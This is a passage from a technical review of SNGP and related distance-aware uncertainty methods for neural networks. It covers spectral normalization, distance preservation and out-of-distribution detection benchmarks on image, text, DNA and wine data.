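Smith and colleagues offer a partial replacement. Image networks reduce resolution by discarding pixels at regular intervals, which loses fine patterns but keeps coarse ones. For example, if a layer keeps every second value, the rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block with α < 1 preserves a share of the coarse difference between two images if coarse patterns dominate the difference to begin with. Extending the proof to a whole network requires coarse patterns to dominate the difference at every intermediate layer too, which they think nobody can prove without further assumptions.

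### Spectral normalization and the bound c

To limit α, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. This norm is W's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a correction g built from matrices and ReLUs is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms.

Computing singular values exactly at every training step would take too long, so the method uses power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a vector v by WᵀW and rescales the result to length 1, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate of the spectral norm is ‖Wv‖. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 and a starting vector with equal entries, the estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. Weights change little between training steps, so an implementation can reuse v from the previous step and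 run only one iteration, the number Liu and colleagues use. If the estimate λ exceeds the chosen bound c, the method replaces W with cW/λ.

The theorem requires α < 1, so c must be below 1 when the correction has a single matrix. Liu and colleagues use c = 6 for CIFAR and ImageNet. Each residual block in their CIFAR network contains two convolutions, which alone could make α as high as 36. At α = 1, the correction can be g(x) = −x, and the block then maps every input to zero. With c = 6, spectral normalization still limits how much the network can stretch distances, but not how much it can shrink them.

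They chose such a large c because smaller values reduced accuracy. They recommend trying increasing values of c and keeping the smallest that preserves the original network's accuracy. They suspect that the usual estimate is imprecise for convolutions and that other layers rescale the result. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured this rescaling in batch normalization, which standardizes each channel of a layer and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In trained image networks, its Lipschitz constant exceeded 1 in 95% of channels and reached about 12.

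The other two applications don't meet the theorem's conditions either. For sentences, Liu and colleagues set c = 0.95 but normalize only BERT's pooler, which is a dense layer after the transformer layers and has no skip connection. They don't normalize the transformer layers because they think pretrained BERT already preserves distance well. For DNA sequences, they use c = 10 on a network with one convolution and one dense layer, without residual blocks.

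Without a skip connection, a small c could even be harmful. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a function with a smaller Lipschitz constant has outputs more tightly concentrated around their mean, which makes feature collapse more likely. This seems a fair criticism of normalizing the pooler, although a shorter length-scale can compensate if the shrinkage is uniform. But in a residual block, limiting g raises the lower bound on the distance between outputs.

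### Gradient penalties and inducing points

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort, Smith, Teh and Gal published in 2020, computes uncertainty from the kernel distance between h(x) and the nearest class centre. It uses a different constraint, a two-sided gradient penalty added during training. The penalty is the squared difference between the size of the gradient with respect to the input and a fixed target. It discourages both very large gradients and gradients near zero, where the network barely responds to the input.

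A gradient penalty is a soft constraint that acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that its effectiveness was sensitive to its weight in the loss, and that training took 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary network. Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with their own Fourier output layer and got lower AUROCs than with the same output layer and no constraint on the hidden layers. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.939 with the penalty and 0.964 without it. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it was 0.777 with the penalty and 0.835 without it.

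DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), the classifier by van Amersfoort and colleagues from the previous section, puts inducing points on top of a spectrally normalized residual network. They preferred inducing points to random features because of variance starvation. In their toy regression, a random-feature layer trained on 1,000 points was properly uncertain in a gap between the data, but after training on a million points, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty on the data.

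DUE also normalizes the batch normalization layers, with c = 3, and places the Gaussian process on all 640 entries of the last hidden layer. An earlier design first reduced them to 25, which makes collapse more likely. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training was only about 3% slower than for an ordinary network.

In the paper, one deep kernel method distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.959 when its hidden layers met DUE's constraints and 0.498, no better than guessing, when they did not. For the earlier 25-entry design, the figures were 0.958 and 0.876. The unconstrained versions also used a different architecture, VGG-19, which is older and has no skip connections, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from spectral normalization.

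Of these options, only reversible networks guarantee that the hidden layers preserve distance. They never reduce the dimension, so they can be bi-Lipschitz throughout, but van Amersfoort and colleagues note that they need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

### What spectral normalization adds to the Fourier layer

A cleaner comparison uses the same network and Fourier output layer with and without spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues include this comparison in their 2022 paper, averaging over ten training runs.

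| Training data | OOD data | AUROC without normalization | AUROC with normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CLINC (requests to a chatbot) | Requests outside its services | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA of ten bacterial classes | 60 other classes | 0.654 | 0.672 |

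On images, normalization made no clear difference. The largest gain, 0.011 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, is about half the reported spread of either result. One would expect this if c = 6 hardly constrains the network.

The gain on CLINC is well outside the reported spread, and calibration error also fell from 0.075 to 0.014. But the CLINC network has spectral normalization on only one layer, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Normalization helped about as much with an ordinary dense output layer, raising the AUROC by 0.025 on CLINC and 0.018 on the DNA task, compared with 0.028 and 0.018 for the Fourier layer. A dense layer doesn't measure distance from the training data, so much of the benefit may have come from ordinary regularization.

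The effect is much clearer on toy problems. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 12 residual layers on the two moons dataset, and all reached close to 100% test accuracy. With the Fourier layer alone, uncertainty still followed the decision boundary, and the network was confident in regions far from both crescents. With spectral normalization added, its uncertainty looked much like that of an exact Gaussian process on the raw inputs.

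The two moons dataset is unusually favourable in two ways that photographs are not. The network expands its input from 2 dimensions to 128, so it doesn't have to discard anything, and straight-line distance in the plane is clearly the right distance.

### Distance preservation or regularization

In August 2026, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* examined why spectral normalization helps. SNGP had tracked the true uncertainty better than deep kernel learning in the study's main benchmark, and the follow-up tested whether spectral normalization would also improve eight other neural methods.

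The tasks were regressions on 13 tables of real inputs with synthetic output values, so the researchers knew the distribution of functions still plausible given the data. They used it to define two targets, posterior variance (the spread of those functions at an input) and posterior excess risk (the network's expected squared error against them). A method's score is the rank correlation between its reported epistemic uncertainty and the target.

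The researchers tested three versions of each method: a plain version, one with spectral normalization at a tuned c between 0.5 and 3, and one with far stronger weight decay than usual. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, was the control for regularization. They retuned the other settings for each version and ran 195 tasks per method.

The measure of distance preservation is the rank correlation between input distance and hidden distance among the closest quarter of 20,000 random pairs of inputs. The table shows changes relative to the plain version.

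| Method | Preservation, spectral norm. | Match to variance, spectral norm. | Match to risk, spectral norm. | Match to risk, weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.172 | +0.077 | +0.103 | +0.049 |
| Laplace with a Gaussian process prior | +0.155 | +0.092 | +0.108 | +0.046 |
| Network that predicts its own error | +0.345 | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.020 |
| Evidential network | +0.184 | +0.154 | +0.109 | +0.023 |
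| SWAG (samples weights near the end of training) | +0.237 | −0.135 | −0.080 | −0.016 |
| Dropout at test time | +0.244 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Ensemble | +0.179 | −0.021 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Ensemble on random subsets of the data | +0.150 | −0.065 | −0.026 | −0.035 |

Spectral normalization improved distance preservation in all eight methods, while weight decay barely changed it. But uncertainty estimates improved only in the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's hidden representation, as SNGP does. The other four use disagreement between several networks or several versions of one network.

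The weight-decay control doesn't settle the question by itself, because spectral normalization may simply have been the better regularizer. In the first four methods, spectral normalization also cut the prediction error to 38–48% of the plain network's, while weight decay cut it only to 64–91%.

The researchers therefore used a regression to separate the change in preservation from the change in accuracy. For the two Laplace methods, a one-standard-deviation rise in preservation went with a rise of 0.40 and 0.51 standard deviations in the match to posterior variance. Better accuracy also contributed, with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.26. Once the regression included both preservation and accuracy, spectral normalization had no remaining effect.

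The same pattern appeared among just the networks with spectral normalization. Where distance preservation rose more, the match to variance improved more, by 0.44 and 0.64 standard deviations. The error-predicting and evidential networks showed no such relation, so preservation doesn't explain their gains.

Deeper plain networks preserved distance less well, with a rank correlation of −0.57 over all methods. For both Laplace methods, spectral normalization helped more as depth increased. Both patterns match what the residual-block theorem suggests, but they are only associations because the tuning procedure chose the depths.

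This is the best evidence so far that spectral normalization can work by preserving distance. The evidence is correlational, because the experiment varied spectral normalization and did not vary distance preservation directly. The two Laplace methods resemble SNGP but have no random features. The data are also tables with standardized columns, where straight-line distance is more meaningful than between photographs, so the result is compatible with the lack of any clear effect on CIFAR.

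### Pixel distance

Even perfect distance preservation is useful only with a suitable measure of distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the distance-preservation constraint assumes a fixed distance measure, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

Suppose the digit 1 is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, with value 1 on a background of 0. Shifting it two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels, a distance of √80, or about 8.9. Adding a bar 8 pixels long and 2 tall at the top of the original turns it into a 7 and changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. In pixel distance, the shifted 1 is more than twice as far from the original as the 7 is.

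A classifier has to reverse this order. For the shifted 1 to end up half as far away as the 7, L₂ must be at least 4.5 times L₁. If a network preserved pixel distance exactly, the Gaussian process would receive the same unsuitable distances that D'Angelo and Henning found when they applied one to raw digits. Classification therefore requires some of the looseness in the theorem's bounds. But the bounds are the same in every direction, so they can't allow the network to be insensitive to a shift without also allowing it to be insensitive to the 7's bar.

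Liu and colleagues acknowledge that pixel distance can differ from what they call semantic distance, and that adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. They offer a proposition that bounds on surface distance still imply looser bounds on semantic distance. But the proposition gives no uniform guarantee, because its constants can differ for every pair of inputs, and some constants always work for any one pair with nonzero distances.

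Data augmentation addresses the problem more directly, because it trains the network to ignore particular changes to an image. With the Fourier layer and no spectral normalization, adding AugMix raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.964 to 0.978 against SVHN and from 0.902 to 0.927 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.855 against SVHN and stayed at 0.797 against CIFAR-10. But augmentation covers only the kinds of change its designers thought of, and only near the training images.

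The last hidden layer may not need to preserve distance between inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* uses measures of neural collapse to choose an earlier layer that still separates different inputs, then fits the uncertainty model to that layer's features. This requires neither retraining the network nor spectral normalization, but the uncertainty model can only distinguish inputs that the chosen layer separates.

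## Evidence on whether these models detect out-of-distribution inputs

Published tests of SNGP have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that it detected OOD inputs better than an ordinary network on both images and text. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found it worse than an ordinary network on both of their image tasks. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* ranked an SNGP variant among the three best of 17 methods at estimating uncertainty in regression. The tests differ in data, uncertainty scores and tuning, and nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

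Good OOD detection also doesn't imply that a model's confidence is well calibrated. Liu and colleagues included IsoMax+, a method that trains a network on distances to class prototypes. It was the best single network at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.918, and it classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. But its calibration error was 0.525, because its average confidence was only about 43%. Results can also differ between near and far OOD inputs, so a single AUROC is weak evidence of how well a model detects OOD inputs in general.

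### The original results

For the CIFAR tests, Liu and colleagues trained a 28-layer image network ten times with each method and scored each input by its largest softmax probability. For CLINC, the chatbot dataset, they used BERT, an early pretrained language model. CLINC has 150 training sentences for each of 150 services, and the OOD inputs are 1,500 requests outside those services. The table gives AUROCs.

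| Training data | OOD data | Plain network | SNGP | Ten plain networks | Ensemble of SNGPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| CLINC | Requests outside its services | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |

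On images, SNGP's advantage over the plain network is larger for far OOD inputs (0.014 and 0.047) than for near ones (0.009 and 0.003). The ensemble of plain networks has a larger advantage on near inputs, and it beats SNGP on both near tests. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that ensembling mostly adds uncertainty near the decision boundary and may change little far from the data. Near OOD images often fall between training classes, so uncertainty at the boundary helps detect them. On CLINC, SNGP and the ensemble perform about equally, but SNGP needs only one network.

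Even an AUROC of 0.96 leaves many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD inputs would also flag about 20% of the familiar ones.

The stated length-scale of 2.0 means either ℓ = 2 or ℓ = 1.41, depending on how one reads the kernel. Liu and colleagues tuned σ on held-out data from the training distribution. They made no comparable adjustment to the plain network, which matters more for the calibration results below than for these AUROCs.

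### The choice of score

The largest softmax probability discards part of what the logits contain, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. With ten classes, a logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the others gives a confidence of 0.978, and so does a logit of 3 with −3 for the others. The Dempster–Shafer score keeps the overall level:

u(x) = K / (K + Σₖ exp(fₖ))

The score is 0.02 for the first set of logits, 0.33 for the second, and 0.5 when every logit is 0. It therefore suits an RBF output layer, whose mean logits all shrink towards zero far from the data.

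With this score, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 for SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.960 with the softmax score. Changing the score raised the AUROC by 0.024, more than the 0.014 gained by replacing the plain network with SNGP.

### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods and averaged the results of three training runs for each. They trained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on ImageNet for 20 epochs.

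The near-OOD images for ImageNet came from two collections. SSB-hard has 49,000 images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000 but easy to confuse with them. NINCO has 5,879 images, which people checked individually to make sure they show none of the training classes. The far-OOD images were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and pictures of textures.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
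| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Plain network with temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| One network with ten output layers | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU (density of hidden representations) | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
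| Ten networks, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| The same ten networks, entropy range | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

SNGP scores below the plain network in every column. Under the same normality assumption as before, its AUROC of 0.884 would mean that catching 95% of OOD images also flags 48% of familiar ones.

The choice of score may explain part of the reversal. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 sets of logits from SNGP for each image and used the mutual information as the score, whereas Liu and colleagues used the largest softmax probability. The last two rows of the table use the same trained networks, so the difference between them comes from the score. The "entropy range" takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives each class, then subtracts the smallest entropy possible within those limits from the largest. On CIFAR-10, using this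 score raised the AUROC by 0.017 for near images and 0.024 for far ones, which is close to SNGP's deficits of 0.025 and 0.028.

On ImageNet, temperature scaling alone, which adds no information about distance, raised the plain network's AUROC for images far from the training data by 0.024, twice SNGP's deficit.

The settings are another possible cause. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's hyperparameters from the paper that introduced it. For SNGP they used 1,024 features and a spectral norm bound of 6, as in the original experiments. The spread of the random frequencies was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, so the length-scale ℓ was 1 and 20, respectively. The last hidden layers of these two networks normally have 512 and 2,048 entries, so the dimension-scaled rule would give length-scales of 16 and 32 after layer normalization. The CIFAR-10 length-scale therefore looks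 very short, although a network trained from scratch can partly compensate. They list no value for σ, which was 20 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment and can affect how inputs rank.

SNGP also did worse at selective prediction, a task without OOD images in which a classifier declines the inputs it is least sure about. Its ImageNet accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates, was 0.892, compared with 0.927 for the plain network. This average depends on the classifier's overall accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its errors, so SNGP may have scored lower because fine-tuning left it less accurate. The plain network started with a pretrained output layer, while SNGP had to learn new output weights for 1,000 classes in 20 epochs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.1% and 76.2%.

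The benchmark shows that published settings don't reliably transfer to another network. Someone without OOD examples couldn't easily notice when they fail to transfer. This evidence doesn't show that a well-tuned SNGP would have performed best.

### Whether an uncertain last layer is enough

SNGP, the variational Bayesian last layer and the network with ten output layers all model uncertainty only in the last layer. All three fall below the plain network in every column.

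The network with ten output layers is the most extreme case, doing no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Its ten linear layers receive the same h(x) and train on the same labels. With fixed features, the cross-entropy loss of a linear layer is convex, so all ten layers probably learn nearly the same function. Their disagreement is then mostly noise from training.

SNGP avoids that failure because it computes its variance directly instead of relying on differences between several fits. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, it passed the test on three clusters of points, so a probabilistic last layer can be enough for simple data. On photographs, the result depends on what the hidden layers preserve and how the last layer uses it.

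DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) helps separate those two factors. Like SNGP, it applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers, but it keeps an ordinary softmax output. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the hidden representations of each class and assigns high uncertainty to inputs that have low density under all of these distributions. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.052 higher than SNGP's for near out-of-distribution images and 0.051 higher for far ones. The two methods used separately trained networks, so their features weren't identical, but hidden representations of this general kind clearly contained information that SNGP's score did not use.

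The Gaussian density depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data. For a class with mean μ and covariance matrix S, its square is

(h(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first axis is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an input 2 units away along the second is at a distance of 4. An RBF kernel with a single length-scale treats both inputs as equally far from a training example at the mean.

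SNGP's variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) has a form similar to a Mahalanobis distance, because Σ is the inverse of a matrix that sums φφᵀ over the training data, with weights p(1 − p). But SNGP measures from zero instead of from a class mean, and its cosine features are bounded, so the variance levels off while a Mahalanobis distance keeps growing. The weights also give training examples that the model classifies confidently almost no influence on Σ, whereas a Gaussian fitted to a class counts all of its examples equally. Any of these differences could explain DDU's advantage on CIFAR-10.

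On ImageNet, DDU beat the plain network on far images but was much worse on near ones, where its AUROC was 0.681 against 0.777. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may lie close to the many dog breeds in the training data and still be hard to assign to any one of them. The softmax probabilities are then spread over several breeds, while the density shows only that the photograph is in a familiar region. This would explain the ImageNet results, although the same pattern did not appear on CIFAR-10.

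### Confidence under distribution shift

A blurred or noisy photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so one can check whether a classifier's confidence on such images matches its accuracy. Liu and colleagues did this with standard sets of corrupted images, and the table gives the calibration errors.

| Test images | Plain network | SNGP | Ten plain networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
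| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

SNGP improves on the plain network in every row and is far better than the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-100. These gains look more impressive than most of the detection results.

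But σ works much like a temperature, and Liu and colleagues did not include a plain network with temperature scaling. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from distance awareness and how much from a better overall level of confidence.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Postels and colleagues, is less favourable to methods that, like SNGP, compute uncertainty from a single network. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* summarises its finding as being that such methods can be competitive at OOD detection and still be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. The table is compatible with this, since SNGP's calibration error on CIFAR-10 is almost six times as high for corrupted images as for clean ones, though it stays below the plain network's.

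Detection can also be tested on corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues did this with slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, and the best AUROC was only 0.64, even though they tuned each method with a ten-step search. The three best combinations of method and output function used either a Laplace approximation or a heteroscedastic network (which predicts how noisy the labels are for each input), and none used SNGP.

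A low AUROC is hard to interpret in this test because a good classifier should be about as confident on a slightly blurred photo of a dog as on the original, if the dog is still easy to recognize. The result therefore isn't much evidence against SNGP as a detector of unfamiliar classes.

### The heteroscedastic variant

Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, combined SNGP with a model of label noise. Their method, HetSNGP, first draws the logits f(x) from the random-feature Gaussian process and then adds noise whose covariance depends on the input:

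u(x) = f(x) + noise with covariance V(x)V(x)ᵀ + D(x)

V(x) has one row per class and only a few columns, and D(x) is diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance let the noise in different classes be correlated, which suits dog breeds that annotators often confuse. The random frequencies have a spread of 1, so ℓ = 1.

The largest experiments used models trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes, and tested their predictions on the standard ImageNet. Fortuin and colleagues report that HetSNGP generally matched SNGP on OOD data and the heteroscedastic method on familiar data. It outperformed both on some harder sets, including corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as well as ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. An ensemble of HetSNGPs also outperformed other ensembles.

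Many of these images are out-of-distribution only in a broad sense. Fortuin and colleagues give the example of cartoon cats and dogs shown to a classifier trained on photographs, where the original labels still apply. Classifying such images correctly is a different task from detecting that a picture of a shoe is out-of-distribution for a model trained on digits.

Adding label-noise variance to the Gaussian process variance could make detection worse. Suppose a familiar but ambiguous dog has a Gaussian process variance of 0.1 and a label-noise variance of 2, while a far OOD input has variances of 1 and 0.2, respectively. The dog has the larger total, 2.1 against 1.2, so a detector should use only the Gaussian process variance.

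Modelling label noise without a Gaussian process seems to make little difference to out-of-distribution detection. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, a heteroscedastic network had AUROCs of 0.781 and 0.778 for near and far out-of-distribution images on ImageNet, almost the same as the plain network's 0.777 and 0.779.

### Pretrained and language models

SNGP's clearest success at detection was on CLINC with BERT, a pretrained language model, but its ImageNet result was disappointing even though that network was also pretrained. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine how well SNGP detects out-of-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues trained the BERT classifier with the new output layer and tuned σ for the task. Requests outside a chatbot's services may also be easier to separate in BERT's representation than unfamiliar objects are in an ImageNet classifier's. BERT is much smaller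 than today's language models, so its result is weak evidence about them.

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, but Hofman and colleagues note that most uncertainty methods assume either such a list or numerical targets. For language models, their software instead offers semantic entropy. This method generates several answers to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61.

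Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, not how far the prompt is from the training data. It is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times. To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, the software can also have the model clarify an ambiguous prompt in several ways and compare the answers. Hofman and colleagues present this as an illustration of the software and do not test it against a distance-aware output layer.

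### Comparison with a known uncertainty

In all the detection tests so far, nobody knows how uncertain the model should have been. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* avoids this weakness by using synthetic outputs, generated from functions drawn from Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees or small Bayesian networks. It combines 13 tables of inputs, these three kinds of function, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training points into 312 conditions, each repeated ten times.

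Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation with posterior excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The SNGP variant, which has an extra output for the noise level, reached 0.65, while deep kernel learning reached 0.38. The top three methods were the SNGP variant and two Gaussian processes applied directly to the inputs, regardless of which kind of function generated the data.

The deep kernel learning model and the SNGP variant differed in more than spectral normalization. Only the deep kernel model compressed its inputs to two to eight numbers before the Gaussian process, assumed the same noise level everywhere and trained on the marginal likelihood. Strong compression makes feature collapse more likely, and training on the marginal likelihood can cause overfitting, so either could account for part of the 0.27 gap.

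The researchers ran 30 trials per method in each condition to find good settings, including a scaling factor for SNGP's length-scale. They trained each candidate on 80% of a training sample and scored it by its likelihood on the remaining 20%. This tuning worked well here, even though it didn't test OOD inputs. It may work better for regression than for classification. Regression outputs vary throughout the input space, so a length-scale that is too long worsens predictions and lowers the validation score. When classes are compact and well separated, the same error may not affect the score.

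SNGP also weights training examples differently in the two problems. The regression version adds φφᵀ/s²(x) to the precision matrix for each example, where s²(x) is the predicted noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.1, an example has a weight of 10 however well the model fits it. When a classifier assigns probability 0.9999 to the correct class, the example has a weight of only about 0.0001. The regression model therefore keeps a strong contrast between regions with and without data, which a very confident classifier can lose. This difference and the tuning may together explain why SNGP did well here and poorly on images, but no experiment has tested this.

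Every method matched posterior variance better than it matched excess risk. Excess risk is the posterior variance plus the squared difference between a model's prediction and the average of the functions that remain plausible. If the variance is 0.01 and the prediction differs from that average by 0.3, the excess risk is 0.10, and 0.09 of it comes from the squared difference, which even an ideal estimate of posterior variance would leave out.

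SNGP did fairly well at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Its two estimates had a correlation of 0.46, close to the average of 0.42 between the true posterior variance and the true noise. For one of the boosted-tree methods, the correlation was 1.00, so the second estimate added nothing to the ranking.

### Red wine among white wines

The same study tested OOD detection on chemical measurements of wine. The researchers trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for Mahalanobis distance to the training data. The table gives AUROCs.

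| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP variant | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest neighbours | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

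On the full set, the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no neural network, did slightly better than SNGP. Bayesian linear regression did as well as an exact Gaussian process, because its variance, like the squared Mahalanobis distance, is a quadratic function of the inputs. Red wines are so far from white ones in these measurements that almost any distance measure can separate them. A high AUROC on such a test therefore gives little reason to prefer SNGP over a much simpler method.

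Most of this advantage disappears when the wines are matched for distance from the training data. SNGP and the two simple distances then do little better than guessing. The ensemble does best because its networks disagreed more on the red wines, which had unusual combinations of measurements even at the same overall distance. An ensemble of plain networks also beat a single SNGP on near-OOD images in the original experiments.

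The exact calculation also gave the matched red wines a higher uncertainty than the white ones, so SNGP missed real uncertainty here. But within the white wines, SNGP's estimates followed the true uncertainty far more closely than the ensemble's did. An OOD test can therefore rank methods quite differently from a direct test of their uncertainty estimates. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not show whether an input is OOD, because the training data may determine the right prediction for an OOD input very well.

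The classifier's AUROC of 0.954 shows that the measurements still separate the matched wines, but the classifier learned from labelled red wines, which an OOD detector doesn't have.
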